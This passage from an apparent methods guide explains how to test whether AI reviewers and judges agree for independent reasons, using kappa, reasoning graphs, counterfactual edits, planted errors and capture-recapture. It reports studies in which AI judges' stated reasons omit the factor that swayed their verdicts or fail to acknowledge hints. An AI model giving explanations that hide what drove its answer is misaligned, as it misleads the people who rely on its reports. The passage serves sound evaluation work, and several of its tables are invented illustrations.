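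The test in step 4 comes from *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), which warns that similarity measures that take less computation can rate contradictory claims as similar. For example, "The sample is large enough" and "the sample is not large enough" share nearly all their words. *Beg to Differ* (2025) offers a precedent for step 5. Its evaluators did not see a model's final answer when they judged whether the model's reasoning steps justified a conclusion.

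Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Strategy Diversity in LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, carried out a similar coding on 80 competition problems, grouping solutions by their "decisive move", the step that determines the form of the argument. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the fact that each tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, with the unused cube on top, and calculates 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260. A solution by GPT-5.4 starts with all 6,561 colourings of eight cubes and subtracts those that use too many of one colour, which also leaves 1,260.

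These are clearly different methods of reaching the same answer. But the coders put GPT-5.4's solution in the same family as a third method, which adds up the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube. Another coder could reasonably put the two in separate families, so the number of distinct reasons depends partly on how finely the coding scheme divides them.

Here is an invented example of the finished coding. Two models reviewed 100 papers, and both called 50 of them flawed. For comparison, the second column covers 50 papers that one model rejected in each of two runs.

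| Reasons that the shared rejection needs | Two models | Two runs of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Same and correct | 18 | 22 |
| Same and mistaken | 6 | 12 |
| Different but compatible | 17 | 13 |
| Conflicting | 9 | 3 |

The two models gave the same reason for 24 of the 50 rejections (48%), compared with 68% for the two runs of one model. The six identical mistakes are the best evidence on whether the models reasoned independently. If the first model relied on a mistake in 16 of its 50 rejections, and other reviewers of the same papers made each of those mistakes 5% of the time, we would expect about one match by chance (16 × 0.05 = 0.8). Six matches suggest a common source, even though the models gave different reasons for most of their shared verdicts.

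Agreement on verdicts belongs on a separate line of the report. If the models also both called 30 papers sound and disagreed on the other 20, they agreed on 80% of verdicts. Publishing only the 80% would hide the nine papers on which they rejected each other's reasons.

### Check whether the coders agree

Coders sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

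κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from how often each coder uses each label. If two coders each mark a random 5% of claims as mistaken, they will agree on 90.5% of claims and have a κ of 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that raw agreement between AI judges looked high when they labelled nearly everything "safe". Error consistency, which measures shared error between two reviewers, has the same form as κ.

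In Beesetty's *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, twelve models solved mathematics word problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as coder, judged whether each answer was correct and whether the model had noticed a necessary detail but later dropped or misused it. Native speakers who judged 179 of the same solutions agreed with the AI coder almost perfectly on whether the answers were correct (κ = 0.932), but barely at all on whether the reasoning had this fault (κ = 0.093).

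The second figure comes from 142 solutions that the native speakers had judged incorrect:

| | Person found the fault | Person did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI coder found the fault | 38 | 56 |
| AI coder did not | 14 | 34 |

The AI coder and the people agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 solutions, or 50.7%. The AI coder found the fault in 66.2% of solutions and the people in 36.6%, so they would agree by chance on 0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634, or 45.7%. κ is therefore (0.507 − 0.457)/(1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

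People can code such a fault fairly reliably. Beesetty had a second group of native speakers judge the same solutions, and the two groups agreed fairly well (κ = 0.659). Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions as the people. On 106 solutions that both could classify, its κ with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so much of the disagreement had come from the instructions. The original prompt defined the fault more broadly, gave no example, and told the model to look for every kind of fault in every solution and to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all of these together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

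The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the new instructions let the AI coder answer "unclear", which removed some awkward cases. The people may also have agreed partly because they had all read the same single example.

Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. One problem depended on puppies "with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out that phrase. The reference answer was 89%, while the translated text supported 11%. On 32 solutions to the faulty translations, the AI coder found the fault 27 times, while the two groups of people found it four and eight times. When coders disagree in one direction, an organiser should read the disputed items before blaming either coder.

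Beesetty also found that half of the incorrect solutions had evidence of more than one fault. When the program could assign only one label to each solution, the share labeled with the dropped-detail fault ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order in which the program checked for faults. Coders should therefore be allowed to give a claim or review several labels.

Low agreement on reasons may thus come from the definitions, instructions or coders rather than from a difference between the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers always give the same reason, but a coder labels each review correctly only 80% of the time. Both labels will be correct for 64% of pairs, so the reviewers will seem to disagree on up to 36% of their reasons. Revising the coding scheme doesn't always solve this. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), coders classified models' reasoning as formal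 or everyday. Under a revised scheme, κ rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for a model trained to reason at length, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for its counterpart without that training.

AI coders may agree and still be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared AI and human assessments of legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The three AI judges agreed with one another far more than the three people did, but the study found that this agreement reflected a pattern the models shared, not human judgment. If only AI coders compare a panel's reasons, they could therefore reintroduce the shared error that the organiser is trying to detect.

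Careful validation can make AI coders useful. Lee and colleagues had people judge whether 80 pairs of solutions used the same approach. Two people agreed on 80% of the pairs, and GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85%. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash code 924 solutions, and people settled the 184 cases where the two models disagreed. The AI coders' κ was 0.95 for whether the result was correct, 0.81 for the strategy and 0.65 for whether the strategy was valid. Their raw agreement was higher on validity (93.9%) than on strategy (85.4%), so without κ their coding of validity would have looked more reliable.

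### Merge the reasoning into one graph

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this comparison. Four small models from different developers each answered a question three times, writing out their reasoning. Another model split each of the 12 answers into steps and recorded which earlier steps, or premises, each step relied on. A program then grouped steps with similar wording, and a language model checked that the steps in each group meant the same thing. This produced a graph with arrows from premises to conclusions.

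The weight of a fact is the share of answers that state it. For any later step,

weight = share of answers that state the step × average weight of its premises.

Suppose all 12 answers state that a trial had 40 patients, and six state that detecting an effect this small requires 200. These facts have weights of 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. If six answers combine them to conclude that the trial was too small, that conclusion has a weight of 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. If answers reach a step from different sets of premises, the calculation uses only the set with the highest average weight. The program then chooses the answer with the highest weight.

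On 1,619 questions about law, science, medicine, stories and logic, this method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote. Over three runs of every question, it corrected the vote 110 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 91 times, so any overall gain is small. It was more useful on the 5.3% of questions where the vote was tied. There it chose correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers. The graph also helped people find the step where two answers diverged. In a study, 18 participants took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graph and 5.1 minutes with the votes and full reasoning, and were equally accurate.

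The graph is more useful than the weights for judging independence. Parulekar and colleagues argue that agreement on steps is stronger evidence than agreement on an answer alone, but acknowledge that an error common to several models also gains weight. In one tax-law question, eight of the 12 answers wrongly assumed that a woman named Alice was the taxpayer. A step with that much support could be an obvious fact or a mistake that the models share.

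The weights can also penalise triangulation. If all 12 answers reach a conclusion from the same premises, it gets a weight of 1. If six reach it by one route and six by an entirely different one, it gets only 0.5, although the second case may be better evidence. This fits the results on questions about stories, where correct answers tended to take different routes and the method did no better than voting.

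People who checked the graphs agreed with 83% of the decisions to merge two steps and 98% of the decisions to keep them apart. About one in six merges may therefore have combined different reasons, so an organiser should check the important ones by hand.

### Do reviewers who agree give the same reasons?

Few studies have yet made this comparison directly, and the largest compares AI judges with doctors. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out important information. In 8,725 cases, a model and the clinicians' assessment both found the answer incomplete. The model identified the clinicians' main concern in only 24.6% of these cases. The concerns partly overlapped in another 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. For example, both found advice about lifting weights during pregnancy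 incomplete, but the clinician wanted a warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the model's response called for a list of symptoms and conditions that should stop the exercise.

Those two reasons are compatible, and both might be worth adding. But a program that rewrote the answer based on the model's reason would leave out the warning the clinician wanted. The models were also barely better than chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones, so many of the shared verdicts were probably coincidences. Stronger models might match clinicians' reasons more often. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also did the coding, guided by a small set of examples that two of the researchers had labelled.

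In *Reasoning Consensus*, answers from a mixture of models shared 28.5% of their steps, compared with 36.9% for answers from one model. Parulekar and colleagues interpret the gap as true diversity of reasoning. Part of it may arise because different models reach different answers more often, which by itself would reduce the overlap. The 36.9% figure is also surprisingly low, since it means a single model repeats only about a third of its own steps.

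*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) found similar variation within one model. When a model gave the same correct answer in two languages, its written reasoning could contain different steps or put the same steps in a different order. This happened in all 21 language pairs tested, even when an overall similarity score was high. Two reviews with different steps could therefore easily come from the same model, so step 8 of the coding procedure includes repeated runs.

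Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the internal activity of 16 openly downloadable models rather than their explanations. They scored how similarly pairs of models represented the same problems, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity was 0.875 before the point where a model's activity began to reveal whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. Pairs were no more alike when they gave the same answer (0.906) than when they gave different ones (0.951). This is consistent with models reaching the same answer in different ways, but the measure is a doubtful guide to reasoning, because untrained models with random settings scored higher than trained ones.

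Reviewers can also share their reasons and still reach different verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses and compare them on particular attributes. When two judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attributes, and when they chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, though their judgments of the plans' attributes agreed. The judges apparently noticed the same things but weighted them differently. A split vote may therefore come from reviewers who would all overlook the same flaw.

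## Change the evidence and plant errors

A reviewer's stated reasons, the ones it writes down, may differ from its operative reasons, the ones that determined its verdict. Comparing reviews, even with careful coding, reveals only the stated reasons. To learn about the operative reasons, an organiser has to change something and see whether the verdict changes.

Suppose two reviewers reject the same 50 papers. Each may have found the flaws, or both may be reacting to clumsy English that the flawed papers happen to share. Collecting more papers of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same rejections. But if the organiser corrects the English and leaves the flaws in place, the verdicts should change if the reviewers were reacting to the English and stay the same if they had found the flaws.

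Verdicts can also change by chance, so every such test needs a control. The simplest is to run the same model twice on the unchanged item, which also shows what result to expect from two reviewers that have everything in common.

### Stated reasons can leave out what determined the verdict

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges choose the better of two texts and give a reason. The researchers gave each text an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again. On 100 pairs of creative writing, all six judges favoured the text with the later date. Changing a text's label from 1950 to 2025 raised the share of judgments in its favour by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the judge. But no judge mentioned the date in more than 5% of its reasons.

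An organiser who read only those reasons might conclude that six judges had judged separately because they praised different qualities, even though one label had swayed them all. Mentioning an influence doesn't remove it either. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. Most of these judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old.

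In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly downloadable models that write out their thinking before they answer. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with six kinds of hint, such as a sign of which answer the user preferred. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In the 2025 experiment that Young extended, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

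A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Part of this gap may arise because the answers are shorter. Still, an organiser who saves only the final review probably loses the more informative text. The rates also depend on the counting method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

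Written reasons do contain some information about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease, with an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure of success was

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

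For example, if an explanation raises the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

However, explanations that are useful on average can still misrepresent particular verdicts. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

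### Change a fact that only one reviewer's reasons need

Suppose reviewers A and B both reject a paper on a clinical trial. A writes that 40 patients are too few, and B writes that the analysis ignores patients who dropped out. If the organiser changes 40 to 400 throughout the paper, only A should become more favourable. If the organiser instead corrects the analysis to account for the dropouts, only B should.

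1. Choose papers that both reviewers rejected for different reasons.
2. For each reason, write an edit that removes the objection. Also write an irrelevant edit of the same length for the same passage.
3. Send every version to both reviewers in new sessions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) warns that a model's original answer can bias its second judgment if it is still in view.
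4. Run reviewer A a second time on every version, as if it were another member of the panel.

Here is an invented result for 100 papers. The figures are the percentages of verdicts that changed from "flawed" to "sound".

| | No edit | Irrelevant edit | Edit removing A's objection | Edit removing B's objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 6% | 9% | 45% | 13% |
| Reviewer A, second run | 6% | 10% | 43% | 14% |
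| Reviewer B | 5% | 8% | 12% | 38% |

Removing the grounds for A's objection changed verdicts more often than the irrelevant edit did, by 36 percentage points for A but only 4 for B. That 32-point gap, compared with a gap of 3 points between the two runs of A, is good evidence that A and B relied on different facts. If B had responded to the number of patients as strongly as A did, the organiser should have concluded that both relied on it, whatever B had written.

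A verdict that doesn't change is harder to interpret. Reviewer A may have rejected the original paper because it had only 40 patients, then rejected the edited version, with 400, because of the dropouts. Asking for the probability that the paper is sound can reveal a shift too small to change the verdict. An edit can also introduce a new flaw, for instance if the text reports 400 patients but a table still lists 40.

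The reviewer can also propose the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models rewrite an item to reverse their own prediction, then tested whether the prediction changed as intended. It also checked whether the models had changed the words that people considered relevant.

Rastogi (2026) used a similar design to test single models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Each model chose among short profiles of films or people to answer a question, then said what was missing from a profile it had rejected. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, said that the profile of a film it had rejected "does not mention the director's death". When Rastogi added a sentence giving the year of a director's death, the model chose that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a season of Chilean football, the model kept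 its original choice.

The overall results were less clear. In the main comparison, with about 380 items and three models, 25 choices switched to the edited profile only after the relevant sentence and 7 only after the irrelevant one. This ratio of 3.57 remained significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of tests. The same comparison was not significant with three other models, or with six options instead of four. Rastogi had designed the experiment to detect a different contrast, which added the same two sentences to a profile that the model had never mentioned, and this was not significant either.

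Rastogi's most robust result came from the irrelevant sentences. With six options, adding such a sentence to a profile led the model to choose that profile more often when it was the rejected one than when it was an unmentioned one (36 items against 9). Any edit near a cited fact may therefore disturb a verdict, which is why step 2 puts the irrelevant edit in the same passage. When Rastogi repeated the question without an edit, using settings that remove randomness, none of the 1,264 choices changed, so chance does not explain the result.

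Some stated reasons are wrong even before anyone edits the evidence. In Rastogi's pilot, about 32% of the specific objections were that the profile lacked a fact it actually contained.

### Give reviewers the same faulty source or different ones

Another test varies whether reviewers share the same bad evidence, while keeping the amount each receives constant. Suppose a paper relies on an earlier trial, and the organiser writes eight summaries of that trial, each with a different mistake. In one condition, all the reviewers get the same randomly chosen summary. In the other, the organiser draws a summary at random for each reviewer. Each reviewer has the same chance of getting any given summary in both conditions, so average failure rates should be similar. If the whole panel fails more often when it shares a summary, the shared source is the likely cause.

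A third condition with a correct summary shows how often reviewers fail even without a planted error. The organiser should also put several runs of one model through all three conditions, to see how much separate sources help when the reviewers are identical.

Zinner used this design in the study of damaged records mentioned earlier. The study's 1,677 tasks involved arithmetic, logical constraints, data extraction and tool use. Each of the eight AI services had to detect the damage, locate it and give the exact correction in a set format.

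| | Separately drawn versions | Same version | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.23% | 59.91% | +0.68 (−0.12 to 1.45) |
| At least four of eight fail | 69.65% | 68.99% | −0.66 |
| All eight fail | 4.59% | 6.98% | +2.39 (0.95 to 3.82) |

In the last row, all eight services failed on 77 tasks with separate versions and 117 with the same one. If they had failed independently at these average rates, those numbers would have been at most about 25 and 28. Even with separate versions, all eight failed together about three times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Task difficulty or common training may explain the difference, and separate sources can't remove either.

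Zinner's main analysis measured how unevenly failures were spread across tasks, relative to what independent failures would produce. For equally accurate reviewers, this measure equals 1 + (n − 1)φ, the denominator in the formula for the effective number of votes. It was 1.129 times as high when reviewers shared the same version of the faulty record, so sharing reduced the panel's effective votes by roughly 11%.

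The study missed its criteria for confirmation because Zinner weighted every task equally, when the protocol called for weighting each group of tasks equally, and skipped a planned check that the study would have failed. Zinner also made the comparisons in the table after the main analysis and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. On two other outcomes, failing to notice the damage and giving a wrong final answer, the data were compatible with no effect. The repair study is therefore more useful as a model for an organiser's own experiment than as an estimate of how much shared sources matter.

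### Plant errors and record who finds them

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in an ordinary paper. Counts of what AI reviewers missed at real conferences included only the weaknesses that people happened to raise. An organiser can plant known errors, record which reviewers find each one, and calculate φ from the misses.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and mathematics, by altering equations, claims, proofs and descriptions of experiments. Six models reviewed 24 of these papers using the same software, which reads a paper one passage at a time. A model received credit only if its comment quoted the altered passage and explained the planted error.

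| Reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% |
| All six together | 83.3% |
| All six, if their misses were independent | 99.3% |

The 0.7% in the last row is the product of the six miss rates. The six models all missed the same 16.7% of the errors, about 24 times as many. Together, the other five models found about two-fifths of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed, whereas independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have found 98% of them.

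Some of this excess must come from errors that are hard for any reviewer to find, and some may come from faulty planted errors. When one of the researchers checked 40 planted errors, 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors. The doubtful 17.5% is about the same as the share that none of the six models found. An organiser should therefore check the errors that nobody found before calling them a shared blind spot.

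The 11.7-point gain over GPT-5.5 alone also needs a control. A second run of GPT-5.5 might find errors that the first missed, so the six models should be compared with six runs of GPT-5.5, the best of them. The models also differed in how much they added. Claude Opus 4.7 found nearly as many errors as GPT-5.5, but per paper it commented on only 0.73 paragraphs that no other model had flagged, compared with 6.36 for GPT-5.5.

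In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, adding 15 machine-learning papers to the astrophysics set. They also had every system review clean copies, because a reviewer that questioned every sentence would find every planted error. On the astrophysics papers, a short prompt listing four kinds of error raised the three models' detection rates by 8 to 16 points over the one-sentence prompt, but the share of clearly false objections on clean copies rose from 1–9% to 17–27%.

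The overlap between systems depended heavily on the type of error. Skepthical, which had to retrieve cited papers, and Claude Code with the long prompt had a φ of 0.27 on astrophysics errors overall, but only about 0.04 on citation errors and on numerical errors. These two systems used the same basic instructions, so sharing instructions doesn't always make systems miss the same errors.

However, the small φ values are based on few errors. Of 45 numerical errors, Skepthical missed nine and Claude Code missed four. A φ of 0.04 corresponds to one error that both missed, and a second such error would have raised φ to 0.23. An organiser needs many more planted errors to show that two good reviewers are independent on one type of error.

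### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The errors that reviewers miss in a test may differ from those they miss in real papers. Nguyen and colleagues used one language model to write the errors and another to check them. They warn that these models may share biases with the reviewers, so the planted errors may be ones that language models easily detect. If every model treats the same false claim as true, none is likely to plant an error that a reviewer could catch only by recognising that the claim is false. The test would then omit the blind spots the organiser most needs to find.

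The checking procedure also favoured errors that a reader could detect, because it kept an error only if something in the paper contradicted it or the altered text was clearly bad practice. A real author who believes a wrong formula may use it consistently, and invented data may contradict nothing in the paper.

The density of planted errors also differs. In the full set of 74 papers, Nguyen and colleagues kept a median of 46 planted errors per paper, far more than a competent paper is likely to contain. Zubeldia and colleagues put four in each altered copy and found no measurable sign that a blatant error distracted reviewers from the others. They couldn't test whether reviewers would behave differently with only one error.

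The choice of errors can change the results even within one type. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude classify their planted citation errors and found that 14 of 45 in machine learning could be rejected from general knowledge of the field, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. This difference accounted for about a quarter of the models' improvement in citation scores from astrophysics to machine learning. Severity labels can also be a poor guide to how hard errors are to find. On machine-learning papers, reviewers found 71% of "subtle" general errors, such as typos, but only 45% of "clear" ones, such as a method that didn't match the results.

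*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) altered the research logic of nearly 150 full papers, which is closer to the faults that matter in peer review than a changed sign is. It also cites studies that used retracted papers, whose authors had reported the errors themselves. These errors are real, but a model's training data may include the retraction, and errors serious enough for a retraction aren't typical. A good test would combine recent corrections, errors planted by human experts and errors planted by models, and report φ separately for each. If φ is low only on the errors that models planted, that is weak evidence about real papers.

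### Estimate how many errors everyone missed

When nobody has planted any errors, the overlap between two reviewers can still give an estimate of how many remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 24 real errors, another finds 20, and 12 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If the two work independently, the second should also have found about half of all the errors, so there should be about 40:

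estimated total = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

Together they found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 errors, which leaves 8 undetected. The mathematician George Pólya published this argument in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976), and Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) analyses how well it performs. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch again. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use for finding software faults to 1992.

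The method works only if the reviewers are independent. If there are really 60 errors, independent reviewers who found 24 and 20 of them would have about 24 × 20 / 60 = 8 in common. An overlap of 12 would then mean that the reviewers tend to notice the same errors, and 28 errors would remain undetected instead of the 8 that the method estimates.

| True number of errors | Overlap expected if independent | Errors both missed | φ implied by an overlap of 12 |
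|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 | 8 | 28 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 68 | 0.42 |

The two reviews fit every row equally well. The formula always selects the first, so shared blind spots make it falsely reassuring. The φ values in the other rows are within the range that Zubeldia and colleagues found on astrophysics papers.

Their data show how large the mistake can be. Of 177 errors in astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 125 and Claude Code with the long prompt found 108. The φ of 0.27 between the two systems implies that they found about 87 of the same errors. Someone who didn't know the true total would estimate it as 125 × 108 / 87, or about 155. Together the systems found about 146 errors, so only 9 would seem to remain, but they had missed 31.

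False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. In ecology, a mistake in reading an animal's DNA can create a "ghost" that nobody catches again, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. Similarly, if 6 of the first reviewer's 24 finds are false and the second reviewer doesn't repeat them, the estimate should be 18 × 20 / 12 = 30, not 40. Reviewers with different specialities also inflate the estimate, because they rarely find the same errors. These effects can offset shared blind spots, so an estimate that looks reasonable may be right only by luck.

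More reviewers allow more elaborate versions of the method, but *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and all substantially underestimated the number of faults.

An organiser who has planted errors can estimate the number of real errors without assuming that the reviewers are independent. If a panel finds 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%, and also finds 32 real ones, the estimate is 32/0.8, or 40 real errors. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the panel has found only half of the real errors, there are 64, and it has missed 32 rather than 8.

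## Judge independence when no correct answer is known

Unlike planted errors, ordinary papers don't come with known answers, so statistics calculated from the votes can't show whether a unanimous panel is right. Vote entropy, for example, is highest when a panel splits evenly, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that it is zero when the panel is unanimous, whether the panel is right or wrong.

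Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time. If every correct answer were reversed, the same votes would come from reviewers who are right 20% of the time. Any method that estimates accuracy from votes alone therefore needs extra assumptions, usually that reviewers do better than chance and that their errors are independent.

### Estimate accuracy from agreement

Consider two reviewers who classify papers as sound or flawed, and who are each equally accurate on both kinds. If their accuracies are p and q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Rearranging gives

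2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

One pair provides one equation with two unknowns, but three reviewers provide three equations with three unknowns. For reviewers A, B and C, the solution for A is

(2p_A − 1)² = (2a_AB − 1)(2a_AC − 1) / (2a_BC − 1).

If every pair agrees on 68% of papers, 2a − 1 is 0.36 for each pair, so 2p − 1 is 0.6 and each reviewer is 80% accurate. 2p − 1 could also be −0.6, which would mean 20% accuracy, but the organiser rules this out by assuming that reviewers do better than chance. The accuracies needn't be equal. If A and B agree on 74% of papers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate.

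Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, give a version for reviewers who are better at recognising one kind of paper than the other. Let ψ be the share of flawed papers that a reviewer calls flawed, η the share of sound papers that it calls sound, and b the difference between the shares of flawed and sound papers. With verdicts scored as 1 and −1, the covariance between independent reviewers i and j is

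(1 − b²)(ψᵢ + ηᵢ − 1)(ψⱼ + ηⱼ − 1).

Both formulas treat high agreement as a sign of high accuracy, which is justified only if the reviewers err independently.

### How dependence looks like competence

The three reviewers in the earlier panel are each 80% accurate but repeat a common verdict on 30% of papers. This raises their agreement rate to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.68, or 77.6%. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 87%.

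This mistake greatly overstates the strength of a unanimous verdict as evidence. A unanimous verdict from three independent reviewers who were 87% accurate would raise even odds to about 312 to 1. The correct figure for this panel, calculated earlier, is 9.1 to 1. For three copies of one model, which always agree, the formula gives an accuracy of 100%.

More votes from the same three reviewers wouldn't expose the mistake. If half the papers are sound, this panel produces each pattern of votes exactly as often as three independent reviewers with 87% accuracy would. Both panels would be unanimous on 66.4% of the papers, for example.

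The results are also misleading if only A and B share verdicts on 30% of papers and C is independent. All three are 80% accurate, but the formula gives 87% for A and B and 74% for C. An organiser who dropped the reviewer with the lowest estimate would therefore lose C, the only independent one. Torrance (1994) describes the same bias in medical diagnosis, where such methods underestimate the error rates of dependent observers and overestimate those of independent ones.

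### Dawid and Skene's method

The best-known method of this kind comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Their method allows more than two possible verdicts and a different error rate for each kind of mistake. For a panel that classifies papers as sound or flawed, it works as follows:

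1. Start with a rough probability that each paper is flawed, such as the share of reviewers who called it flawed.
2. Treat these probabilities as a provisional answer key. Use them to estimate the share of papers that are flawed and how often each reviewer is wrong on flawed and on sound papers.
3. Use these error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each paper is flawed, multiplying the reviewers' likelihood ratios as if their errors were independent.
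4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose that step 2 gives reviewer A an accuracy of 90% and reviewers B and C 60% each, and that half the papers are flawed. If A calls a paper flawed and the others call it sound, the odds that it is flawed are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the method accepts A's verdict over the majority's. In the next round, this paper raises A's estimated accuracy and lowers the others'. This helps if A really is more accurate, but it reinforces the mistake if A only looked better because it often agreed with a sibling model on other papers.

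Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted the same model to readings by three radiologists, who each examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men, about 91, had thickening of the lining around the lungs, and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of these cases. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed only about two of the 91 men. The second radiologist seemed the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the results would also fit correlated errors by the other two.

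The method has had mixed results with AI reviewers. It hardly helped in Kohli's study of nine models. In *CARE*'s tests, it was right 73.5% of the time about whether comments were toxic, compared with 69.1% for a majority vote. But on one test of which of two answers was better, it was right only 55.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a majority vote.

### Can the votes reveal dependence?

The number of reviewers partly determines whether their votes contain enough information to test independence. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of "sound" and "flawed" verdicts. Because the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, only seven can vary freely. Dawid and Skene's model has seven unknowns here: the share of flawed papers and two error rates per reviewer. Walter and Irwig explain that estimating these unknowns uses all the information, leaving none to test the assumption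 of independence.

With two reviewers, the method has five unknowns and only three free frequencies, so the organiser needs outside information even to estimate accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with two AI reviewers and supplied 400 human labels as a starting point.

Four reviewers are enough to test the independence model, because their verdict patterns have 15 free frequencies and the model has nine unknowns. Suppose four reviewers, each 80% accurate, all repeat a common verdict on 30% of papers and judge the rest independently. They would split two to two on about 108 of 1,000 papers. Independent reviewers who were as accurate as each other and had the same agreement rate would do so on about 75. This difference is evidence against the independence model but doesn't show why it fails. Varying difficulty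 among papers could also produce more unanimous verdicts and more even splits than the model predicts.

A poor fit also doesn't show which reviewers are dependent. Suppose half the papers are sound and all four reviewers are 80% accurate. A and B give a single shared verdict on 30% of papers and judge the rest independently, while C and D are independent. Exactly the same pattern of votes would come from a panel in which A and B are independent and 87% accurate, while C and D are 74% accurate and share errors, so no number of papers could distinguish the two explanations.

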